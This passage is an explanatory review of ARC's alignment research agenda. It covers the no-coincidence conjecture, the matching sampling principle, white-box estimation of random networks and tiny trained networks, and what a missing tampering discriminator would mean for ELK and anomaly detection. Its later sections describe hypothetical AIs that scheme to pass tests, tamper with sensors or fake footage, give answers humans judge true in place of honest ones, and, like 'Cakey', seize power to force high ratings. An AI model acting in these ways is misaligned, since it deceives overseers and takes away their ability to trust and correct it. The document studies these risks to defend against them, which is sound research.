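ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and its belief in it is "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in its overall agenda. ARC writes that a refutation might cause it to "lose faith in our belief that neural networks are explainable" and change its research direction. But it adds that the conjecture could also be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, because ARC had stated it incorrectly. ARC considers it more likely that the conjecture is true for an unsatisfying reason. One reader pointed out, for example, that if the circuits contained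 only Toffoli gates, a common kind of reversible gate, an input of all zeros would always give an output of all zeros. No circuit would then have property P, and a verifier could satisfy the conjecture by rejecting everything. ARC avoids this by using every possible three-bit gate.

Hilton also told a reader that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. A circuit having the property would then not be an outrageous coincidence, so Gowers's principle would not apply. ARC could then try again with another property.

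A refutation that survived such repairs would be much more serious. It would mean that even a behaviour that seems extremely unlikely to arise by chance can have no structure behind it, or none that can be described briefly. ARC could still argue that trained networks are different, because training builds them through many small improvements instead of choosing freely among all possible circuits. But ARC would then be relying on an assumption about training instead of a general principle of mathematics.

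A proof of the conjecture would not show that ARC's approach works, either. V might work by some trick that doesn't correspond to any structure in the circuit. And the conjecture requires only that the right advice exists, so finding it might take too much computation.

### Random neural networks

ARC ultimately cares about neural networks, which rarely resemble random shuffles. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when an untrained network with random weights behaves like a random function. The answer depends on the activation function, σ, which is the rule each unit applies to the signal it receives.

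Suppose the signals for two different inputs are uncorrelated at one layer. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, their correlation at the next layer is

(average of σ)² ÷ (average of σ²),

where the averages are over a standard bell curve. For ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this comes to 1/π, or about 0.32. One layer is enough to make unrelated signals resemble each other, and further layers push the correlation towards 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function whose average is zero, the correlation stays at 0. Signals that start out partly correlated become less so, exponentially fast, as they pass through more layers. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero and has a similar effect.

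Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Each input is either 1 or −1, and the supposedly rare property is that no combination of inputs makes every output negative. As before, V must accept at least one piece of advice for every network with the property, and no advice for 99% of random networks.

As printed, this version seems to fail. There are 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. If these outcomes are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, so V can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of all random networks. Counting only half of the outputs would fix this, since the property would then be extremely unlikely when n is large. This is the kind of refutation ARC meant when it warned about mistakes in the statement, and it isn't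 evidence against the belief behind the conjecture.

The mathematical result about activation functions still stands, but it is weaker than what is known about reversible circuits. In a network of realistic width, the outputs for different inputs remain slightly dependent on one another. This dependence shrinks only polynomially as the network gets wider, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The result also concerns networks before training, so it can serve as a baseline for what to expect by chance, but it does not show that a trained network's behaviour has an explanation.

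Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's original conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave structure that people can detect. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find some inside AI models. A refutation alone would not show that such circuits can be common, because the circuits that defeat each verifier might be extremely rare.

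One reader of ARC's post suggested changing the property to get closer to real models. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, would have the new property if it predicted some source of text unusually well. ARC most wants to explain this coincidence, because a trained network predicts text far better than a random one does.

### Facts that are true for no reason

Several readers thought the general principle was false. One cited a theorem of Gödel's that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and noted that some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break. He thought it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together. ARC answered that it isn't asking for proofs. Chebyshev's observation about the primes has a convincing heuristic explanation but no unconditional proof, and V can accept advice that falls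 well short of a proof.

The reader was not persuaded. He favoured the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that often the only way to learn what a simple system will do is to run it. He thought most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true", and that mathematicians don't notice because they choose to study the unusual cases they find beautiful.

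Hilton accepted that many things are true for no particular reason, but proposed using the length of their descriptions, instead of mathematical taste, to distinguish them from outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about 10 of them will be, and those 10 need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is much less likely than expected after allowing for the number of bits used to describe it.

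This also deals with a standard example of mathematical randomness, Chaitin's Omega, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. No program can predict its first k binary digits much better than by guessing, so the actual digits had a probability of only about 1 in 2ᵏ. But a statement listing those digits takes about k bits, so its probability is no lower than its length allows. Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator should give very few true statements a probability much lower than their length allows.

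The reader replied that any fixed system of heuristics will have a Gödel statement, which the system will treat as a coincidence. This is partly right, since Christiano and colleagues use a similar self-referential sentence to show that no estimator can become fully confident of every true statement. But they know of no such argument against soundness, which only requires that an estimator never become fully confident that a true statement is false. The objection therefore rules out a stronger claim than the one ARC needs, although the lack of a known obstacle is only weak support for ARC's approach.

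ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes on the no-coincidence principle, takes the view that the principle should hold for "squishy systems", roughly those that can be compressed, but not in general. The notes then state possible versions of the principle to test, but a later edit marks these versions as not counting.

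ARC has some experimental evidence for its view. When a reader asked why anyone should expect a short explanation for a circuit picked at random from all those with property P, ARC replied that it had tried this with small reversible circuits, and that their structure made it immediately obvious why they had the property. But small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see, and ARC agrees that this leaves open what happens in larger circuits. There, it relies mainly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

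### What if the explanation is a list of facts?

Another reader was willing to believe that explanations exist, but doubted that they would have a structure ARC could use. A network has to store an enormous number of facts to predict text well, and most of its success may come from these facts rather than from anything like reasoning. He asked whether ARC would accept, as an explanation, that the network had learned a compressed table of its training data, full of special cases, and filled in the gaps between them.

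ARC's best guess is that an explanation would be a model of the network's activations that learns the same regularities as the network, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", without needing a deeper reason for each one. A network that has memorised many arbitrary facts would then still have an explanation, though the explanation would have to contain those facts too. Such a network would therefore not be a counterexample to ARC's belief that network behaviours have explanations.

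The reader thought such an explanation would miss the hard part of alignment, because the items in the table might interact dangerously and a catastrophe might come from many outputs that each look harmless. ARC had already conceded that its picture wasn't fully worked out and that it would answer "I don't know" to some follow-up questions.

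## What if the explanation exists but costs too much to find?

Even if every behaviour has an explanation, finding it may take far more compute than training the model did. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC named the search for explanations as the natural candidate for its plan's main technical risk. Christiano had some intuition for why ARC should be able to define an explanation and check whether it covers a new case, but none for why ARC should be able to find one.

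### Searching for the model and its explanation together

Christiano's case for optimism starts with the similarity between finding explanations and training models. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores explanations, developers can search for a good one. Suppose GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, tends to use the words "happy" and "smile" together. If an explanation of this tendency fits in 175 billion numbers, a random search for it should take no longer than a random search for the model.

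Training changes a model gradually, and the explanation has to change with it. If there is a good explanation after one step, the change it needs for the next step must be no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thought that if this worked for a search that tries small random changes, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent too.

An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while explaining a correlation between cells might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano answers with the example of gliders, which produce a noticeable correlation only if they often form by chance in a random grid. Searching random cells with as much computation as the simulation uses should therefore turn up gliders as quickly as the simulation does.

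This led him to conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding *and running* the model. He said only that this looked plausible and that nobody had found a clear counterexample. Gliders are a favourable case because the random process that makes them important also reveals them. A model's plan for a very rare situation could be just as important but never appear while anyone is watching the model run.

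### The matching sampling principle

In 2022 ARC had no standard for deciding when an explanation was good enough. Since 2025 it has used random sampling as the standard, for reasons it explains with a simple training scheme. A developer builds a slow, careful detector that outputs 1 if the model's action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, then trains the model until the detector's average output is acceptably small. The developer could estimate this average by running the model on random inputs, but that takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

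Suppose an action is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Real networks won't divide so neatly, but ARC hopes that explanations will provide the same kind of shortcut.

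The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ on a random input x. An estimator, G, receives the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and has to estimate the average output. It must meet three requirements:

1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
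2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has checked.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator is compared against 10,000 samples. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the estimate can be off by about half a percentage point. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, and one estimator has to work for every network with the same architecture.

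As it stands, this version is too easy to satisfy, because π could just contain the average output for G to copy. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, c, which it calls the context. The explanation can't depend on c, and the estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The second requirement becomes

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)].

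A 100-bit context c has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for π to list all the answers. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be accurate for every context, because c could be the code of an arbitrary program that the network then runs, and an explanation that doesn't depend on c couldn't explain that program.

### Why reasoning might keep up with sampling

Sampling is hard to beat because random samples are usually representative, whatever the reason for the network's behaviour. ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but a mechanistic estimator has to identify its cause.

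An estimate of a circuit's output can be wrong because different parts of the circuit use the same input. Suppose a circuit takes random bits, checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, checks whether x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. If we treat the checks as independent, the probability that it outputs 1 is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. But both checks succeed whenever all three bits are 1, so the true probability is 1/8. The explanation can include the fact that the checks share x₂.

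The output might also depend only on the first 10 bits, with the circuit outputting 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations by chance. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

If it has time for only 512 of them, it counts those and assumes that the rest are split evenly. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC states the general principle as *matching* sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, because they contain much more structure.

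### Finding the explanation during training

The principle so far requires only that a good explanation exists. ARC has a "train and explain" version that also requires someone to be able to find it. Let T be a training algorithm, which turns a string of random bits, s, into weights θ. The bits determine the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm, E, that turns the same bits into an explanation π, with

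time(E) ≤ constant × time(T).

The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both c and s. Because E receives the same random bits as T, it can follow the training run and add to the explanation as the network develops. If this takes as long as training did, the developer's computing costs double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. The formal statement would also allow a constant factor of 1,000, which no developer could afford.

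In this version, the estimator doesn't have to check whether the explanation is true. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked the search could report this but couldn't prove it concisely. If the estimator had to check such claims, ARC would allow it extra time in proportion to the number of weights. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

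In another version, a single estimator would have to handle every computer program that stops within a million steps, given an explanation of each. Solving this would solve the main version for every architecture, because a program can simulate any network. ARC also considers random programs with no explanations. As the estimator gets more time, its answer has to approach the truth for every program, so it would probably have to search for structure itself. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold".

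The tolerance ε can also be dropped. One can define a larger network that runs the original on m inputs and averages the results, instead of asking for a more precise estimate. Matching a single run of the larger network is the same as matching m samples from the original. This version is nearly equivalent to the main one, as long as the same estimator works for every m.

One way to look for explanations is through compression. ARC suggests first finding an estimator that works without an explanation on networks that nobody can compress efficiently. For any other network, the explanation would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds it. ARC hopes that any structure that could make the estimator wrong would also make the network easier to compress. It isn't clear whether an algorithm could find the shorter program as quickly as training finds the network.

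In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without any training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe the finished network. This description is very short, but using it means repeating all the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He calls this part of the agenda half-baked, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

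### What a counterexample would look like

A single network that nobody can explain wouldn't refute any of the main versions, since someone might still invent an estimator that handles it. The breaker needs to defeat every possible estimator:

| Version | What the estimator receives | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No explanation | An architecture on which every mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, on average over random weights |
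| Any weights | The best short explanation that exists | An architecture where, for every mechanistic estimator, some choice of weights makes it do worse than sampling whatever short explanation it receives |
| Train and explain | An explanation found in roughly the time training takes | An architecture where, for every mechanistic estimator, some training algorithm produces networks that no comparably fast search can explain well enough |

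If the version for any weights is true and "train and explain" is false, explanations exist but take too much compute to find. To show this, the breaker would need a family of training runs in which the compute needed to find an explanation grows faster than the compute needed for training. If finding an explanation always took 50 times as much compute as training, the method might be uncompetitive, but the conjecture wouldn't be refuted.

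All these refutations depend on the word "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. If estimators didn't have to be mechanistic, one could run the network on random inputs and meet the requirements for speed and accuracy on average. Without a formal definition, a breaker might show that every known mechanistic method fails, and the builder could still reply that nobody has thought of the right one yet. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its research, but others would need a formal definition to use in a proof.

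### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on networks that haven't learned anything, where the explanation can be empty. It began by asking what fraction of all directions in n-dimensional space are within 90 degrees of all k randomly chosen directions. This is equivalent to asking how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros.

If the k conditions were independent, the answer would be 1 in 2ᵏ. For two directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, assuming independence gives a quarter, but the true answer is a third. ARC's algorithm processes the directions one at a time and approximates the combined condition with a polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. The simplest way to fit the polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Using a special family called Hermite polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε². When ε is 0.01, this factor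 falls from 100 million to about 10,000.

Similar methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true. They also estimate the permanent of a random matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with a plus sign on every term. ARC has since described these methods as "relatively general" for averages of random products.

The next problem was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Deeper layers are harder because their neurons depend on the same earlier neurons and so tend to vary together.

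ARC handles this with cumulants, statistics that measure how variables vary together. The cumulant of one variable is its average, and the cumulant of two variables is their covariance. Higher cumulants measure relationships among three or more variables that the lower ones don't capture. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, which it knows exactly, and uses each layer's cumulants to estimate those of the next. For ReLU, it does this by approximating the function with a polynomial.

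Calculating every cumulant would take too long, so for a network with n neurons in each layer, the algorithm only goes up to groups of d neurons, where d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is less than 1/ε². With 1,000 neurons in each layer, it would track pairs when competing with two million samples, and triples only when competing with more than a billion.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms for this problem that use no samples, with theoretical results and experiments. ARC reports that the methods beat sampling for very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC is very confident that someone can improve them significantly.

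Random networks are only a first step, since ARC plans to start with an untrained network and adapt the estimate at each step of training. The closest it has come to testing that plan is with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training changes only the second. ARC doesn't expect the usual cumulant method to work here, because the cumulants the method leaves out might be the largest.

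The proposed explanation for this network is a set of tables describing the polynomial that best approximates it. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables while the network trains. The estimator must then sum an infinite series calculated from them, a problem ARC had only partly solved when it described the work in late 2025. Even a complete solution would not cover deeper networks or networks in which training changes every layer.

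Random recurrent networks may be harder still. They reuse the same weights at every step, so they can run arbitrary programs, and interesting structure is much more likely to arise by chance. ARC thinks a method for estimating them might be major progress towards the full principle.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the problem of random MLPs to the public in a contest held with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program has a fixed computing budget and can use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

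The first results were not encouraging for that prediction. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers therefore changed the networks to make methods based on cumulants more competitive:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
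| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Computing budget per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations | about 2.2 × 10¹² operations |
| Prize money | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In both phases, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. AIcrowd scores an entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the budget it uses, and treats any share below a half as a half. Lower scores are better, so an entry can improve its score by using less of the budget as well as by being more accurate.

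Phase 2 is still open in early October 2026, and submissions close on the 17th. AIcrowd was still testing the Phase 1 entries on new networks when it announced Phase 2, so the remark about sampling describes the leading methods and is not a final result. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the organisers will announce the winners on 15 November.

ARC's theoretical work assumes a fixed number of layers and a width that grows without limit, so the Phase 1 results, on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, don't contradict it. But the MSP is supposed to hold for every architecture, so these networks fairly test whether anyone yet knows how to match sampling on them. If a mechanistic method wins Phase 2, it will have won on networks that the organisers chose partly to suit such methods. Neither phase tests whether anyone can *find* an explanation, because random networks have no learned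 structure to explain.

### Tiny trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, offered as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. They perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of why it performs well. It has studied three networks for the second-largest task closely:

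| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full understanding, much cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, no competitive estimate |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network's answer depends on the difference between two outputs, and a few straight lines divide the possible inputs into regions where this difference follows a simple formula. ARC checked the regions one by one and found that the network switches its answer almost exactly where the two numbers are equal. The sliver where it switches too early or too late accounts for its error rate of 1 in 13,000.

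ARC also uses a stricter test called surprise accounting, which is similar to the score that penalises an explanation for its length. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself, measured in bits, to the surprise that remains given the explanation. For a full understanding, the total should be no more than the number of bits that training used to select the network. For the smallest network the total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly meets the test.

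Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The 432-parameter network is too large even for that, so researchers looked for recognisable parts of the calculation instead.

Two neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. One stores the previous maximum, and the other stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the numbers 3 and 5, the first neuron holds 3 and the second holds 2. If 4 comes next, the first changes to 5 and the second to 0. Three more neurons use these two to calculate related quantities, one of which involves the maximum of all the numbers except one. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was 99% accurate.

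But ARC couldn't use this knowledge to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. It poses the challenge of estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Because someone could get one network right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered copies. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

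One reader who tried found that the activations of four neurons closely followed a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network became perfectly accurate when he set every number except the largest two to zero, and that disabling almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy. ARC asked him whether he could turn his account into an estimate, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He replied with a way to calculate the network's final state by tracking which neurons were active at each step, but did not provide the estimate.

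This is a serious gap for a programme that hopes to explain networks with a trillion parameters. But nobody has shown that an efficient method is impossible, so it is not a counterexample to "train and explain". People did most of the analysis by looking for parts they could recognise, which ARC regards as a warm-up for an automatic method. Such a method might do better on large networks, since ARC's estimates for random MLPs improve with width and the networks analysed here have only a few neurons. ARC doesn't have an automatic method yet, but in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that techniques for finding mechanistic explanations would be part of his main focus for the following six months.

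### Rare outputs from language models

ARC also tested its ideas on language models in its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. In what ARC describes as a simple setting, a transformer always outputs the token, or piece of text, to which it assigns the highest probability. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token on random inputs, including tokens so rare that ordinary sampling might never produce them. This stands in for estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic.

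When a reader asked whether the results supported ARC's approach, Matolcsi said he thought it was a nice paper but that its main result was negative, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that these were only the first experiments and weren't conclusive evidence against anything. The paper shows that one early method did worse than an alternative, not that every mechanistic method would.

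More generally, a tiny probability can be smaller than the error in an estimate of it. If a catastrophe happens once in a trillion runs, an estimate that is accurate to one part in a million is too imprecise to be useful. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed this among the objections that worried him most.

### What should the search try to explain?

Matolcsi's 2025 objections concerned an earlier form of the plan, in which a search would build an explanation piece by piece until it had used a fixed share of the training budget. He thought the search might spend its budget on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A scoring rule that rewards deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's laws. There could be countless such connections, about the world and about the model's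 own behavior, and following them could take arbitrarily more compute than training did.

The search therefore has to stop somewhere and accept some facts without explanation, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". Matolcsi calls these empirical regularities. But the search mustn't treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as one, because a scheming model could also behave well in tests. He didn't know how to define a rule under which the search would accept the first fact but keep investigating the second. He thought the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

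While Matolcsi was at ARC, most of its theoretical work assumed that a reliable but slow catastrophe detector was available. The search for an explanation could then focus on whatever affected the detector's output. He agreed that this might make the problem easier in theory, but ARC had no method for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

Another difficulty arises when a model uses outside tools. An explanation of why it solves problems correctly may have to include the fact that its calculator works. ARC answered that the explanation needs to contain no more information than the model does. Matolcsi couldn't see how such an explanation could account for the model's success, which depends on how the tools actually behave.

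One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Training finds a workable balance between the facts a language model memorises and those it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying which are which. A search for explanations might do the same if its scoring rule were close enough to the one used in training. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training only has to find a model that performs well, and that model may be a schemer. The search for explanations also has to reveal the scheming, even if this makes the explanation no simpler and no better at accounting for the model's performance.

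The ARC researcher at first hoped to set empirical regularities aside while ARC worked on a general theory of explanations. After talking with others, he agreed that no realistic use of the theory could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. A reader suggested using a second network to generate the inputs, which would make every question about the model purely mathematical. Matolcsi pointed out that the second network would also have to be trained on real data and would need its own explanation.

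Christiano gave a different answer in 2026. He said ARC had been willing to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. He agreed that this was "scary", because good behaviour might also be accepted without explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside the system, such as which names appear together in text.

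This also changes what goes into an explanation of limited size. ARC wants one explanation, about the same size as the model, that helps answer typical questions about it, rather than having to choose which behaviours to explain. A very specific question might need a little extra advice, about as long as the question itself. The estimator can work out minor, unstructured details when it needs them, as when it checks the 1,024 combinations in the circuit. Christiano said this made the agenda look much more ambitious, but also easier to prove wrong.

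For outside data, he would choose the simplest facts from which the model's behaviour follows. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that preferred simple facts would not choose it. Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center describes a way to combine such facts with mechanistic reasoning. For example, if someone knows that the inputs follow a bell curve but not where it is centred, they can use samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the model's average output from the curve.

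The advantage can be large for rare events. Suppose the inputs follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and happen to be centred on 0, so that they exceed 3 about once in 740 inputs. With enough samples, estimating the centre and calculating this frequency from it gives a squared error about 70 times smaller than counting how many samples exceed 3. Real data won't follow a curve that anyone knows in advance, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

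Christiano's revision answers the objection about where to draw the line, because it no longer depends on anyone's judgement of which behaviours are important. But it requires explaining all of a model's learned structure, which ARC can't yet do even for a network with 432 parameters. He thinks if ARC fails, it will probably already have failed on systems that involve no outside data. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

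### Playing chess against an exhaustive search

Matolcsi's worst case for safe distillation was checking a fast chess program against minimax. The MSP wouldn't settle this case even if it were true, because its time limit depends on how long the whole computation being estimated takes to run. A computation that measures how often the fast program agrees with minimax has to include minimax, so an estimator could take as long as an exhaustive search of chess and still satisfy the principle. A detector for the fast program has to finish in about the time of a single move.

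ARC could choose a quantity that takes less computation to calculate, such as how often the fast player beats a particular opponent. Christiano gives the value of a queen as an example. Given a chess program and its opponent, ARC should then be able to calculate from the program's structure that losing its queen makes the program, say, 96.2% less likely to win, and do so more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

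## If such a counterexample stands, what fails with it and what is left?

If the breaker finds a predictor in which tampering and success have different mechanisms that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, MAD fails in the worst case because it has no discriminator to use. In an interview with AXRP (2023), Xu said ARC wants MAD to guarantee that a system reasons in unfamiliar situations as it did in training. Without that guarantee, a model's good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

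Such a counterexample would also damage approaches other than MAD. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano reviewed the main approaches to alignment and concluded that none could work for arbitrarily capable systems without either another fact about tampering or an assumption about how the best decision-making works. One such fact is that tampering tends to make cameras disagree when the AI carries out only half the plan.

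Besides the counterexample, this conclusion requires that the best way to act is to train a sophisticated predictor and choose plans by their predicted outcomes, and that tampering can't be told apart from success in any sophisticated predictor. One such predictor is enough to defeat a method that has to work in every plausible world, but if equally good predictors existed in which tampering was visible, developers could try to build those instead. Leaving out the planner might not help, because training could produce a network that plans in this way internally.

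### Training and interpretability

Christiano and colleagues spent most of their 2021 report looking for labels and penalties that would give an honest reporter a better score than a human simulator. If no efficient discriminator exists, gradient descent has no honest reporter to find, however well one would have scored. Christiano says this would make these proposals "complete non-starters".

This step requires that no efficient discriminator exists, but it assumes nothing about planning. If one exists and people only lack a general method for producing it, gradient descent might still find it, and a training objective that rewarded honesty would be valuable. Christiano told a reader that identifying the mechanism behind a forecast was part of ARC's approach to ELK, and that someone might solve ELK without it, so there may be other ways to find an honest reporter. But a reporter that always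 answered "Is the diamond in the vault?" correctly would itself distinguish tampering from success, so no such reporter could exist if making that distinction were intractable.

Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves a different limit on training. No feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if one exists and the feedback is perfect. The agent may learn to give answers that people would judge to be true, as the human simulator does. The theorem doesn't cover penalties that depend on a reporter's internal calculations, or methods that usually work but carry no guarantee, though these would also fail if there were no discriminator.

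Current training methods have trouble even without a proven obstacle. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to steer models on tasks that people can't supervise. Some of the methods use no human labels, while others train on easy questions in the hope that the model will also do well on hard ones. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique performed reliably on all three of the paper's challenges. A better method might succeed on the same models, so these results are not evidence that the discriminator is missing.

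If a discriminator exists but nobody knows how to reward a model for learning it, researchers might still find it by using interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, to examine the predictor. If no discriminator exists, they can't find one however well they understand the predictor, just as someone who understands every step of an encryption method may still be unable to read a message without the key.

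The danger from these failures depends mostly on how AI systems plan, though the failures themselves don't. A predictor that can't tell tampering from success does little harm until something searches for plans with good forecasts, so a developer who never used the predictor's forecasts to choose actions would face much less danger.

Such a counterexample would also threaten ARC's broader plan for giving an AI good goals. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the plan with Cakey, an AI that learns to bake cakes for people to rate from 1 to 10. Once intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. To avoid this, people would try, without training Cakey itself, to extract the knowledge it would have learned. They would use ELK to connect this knowledge to familiar concepts, such as whether people are alive, and then score possible futures.

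The scores would be higher for futures in which people are safe and can decide later what they want, so nobody would have to settle now what a good distant future looks like. A new AI would then learn from these scores. The plan needs only simple facts about people's safety, but it can't work without them. If nobody can tell real safety from a convincing imitation, the new AI might get a high score by producing the imitation.

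### Debate, reward modelling and values

In Christiano's story about an AI that learns physics from videos, people must either trust a predictor they don't understand or fall behind developers who use one. Debate and amplification face the same dilemma. Imitative generalization does not resolve it without a discriminator, because the hypotheses it finds may be as opaque as the predictor.

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano sees an upside to debate falling behind, since it would then produce a less competitive system instead of one that tampers with its sensors. But the result could still be catastrophic if less careful developers gain a large enough advantage and developers don't coordinate.

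The argument against debate depends almost entirely on the assumption about planning. If plans that people can follow work nearly as well as opaque ones, debate is still useful. Christiano and colleagues worry that opaque planners will work so well that somebody deploys them despite the risks. That possibility is a good reason to prepare, but their worry isn't evidence that it will happen.

In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI system's work with help from less capable AI assistants, then train the system on those judgements. Christiano thinks this could succeed where debate fails, but only if people and their assistants can protect the sensors from tampering. The attackers might plan with opaque predictors that the defenders can't safely use, so the defenders would need some other advantage. He finds it very plausible that they would have one, but this assumption would have to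 be checked empirically. Defence would also be easier against an AI deployed where it has few opportunities to reach its own sensors than against one that runs a large part of the economy.

Other researchers study how training shapes an AI's values and habits, often by comparing AIs with people. One reader of Christiano's post was more optimistic about an AI that learned what people value, because it should easily work out that they don't want deceptive pictures. That would help if the AI could recognise a deceptive picture, but if it chooses plans using a predictor whose output doesn't show whether a picture is deceptive, it could want to protect the diamond and still pick a plan that fakes the footage.

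The assumption about planning also matters. An AI that acted mostly from habit, without searching through many possible plans, would be less likely to discover tampering. But Christiano argues that if searching with a predictor is effective, this research must eventually deal with systems that do it, whether developers build the search or training produces it. Experiments could show in advance whether real predictors have the problem.

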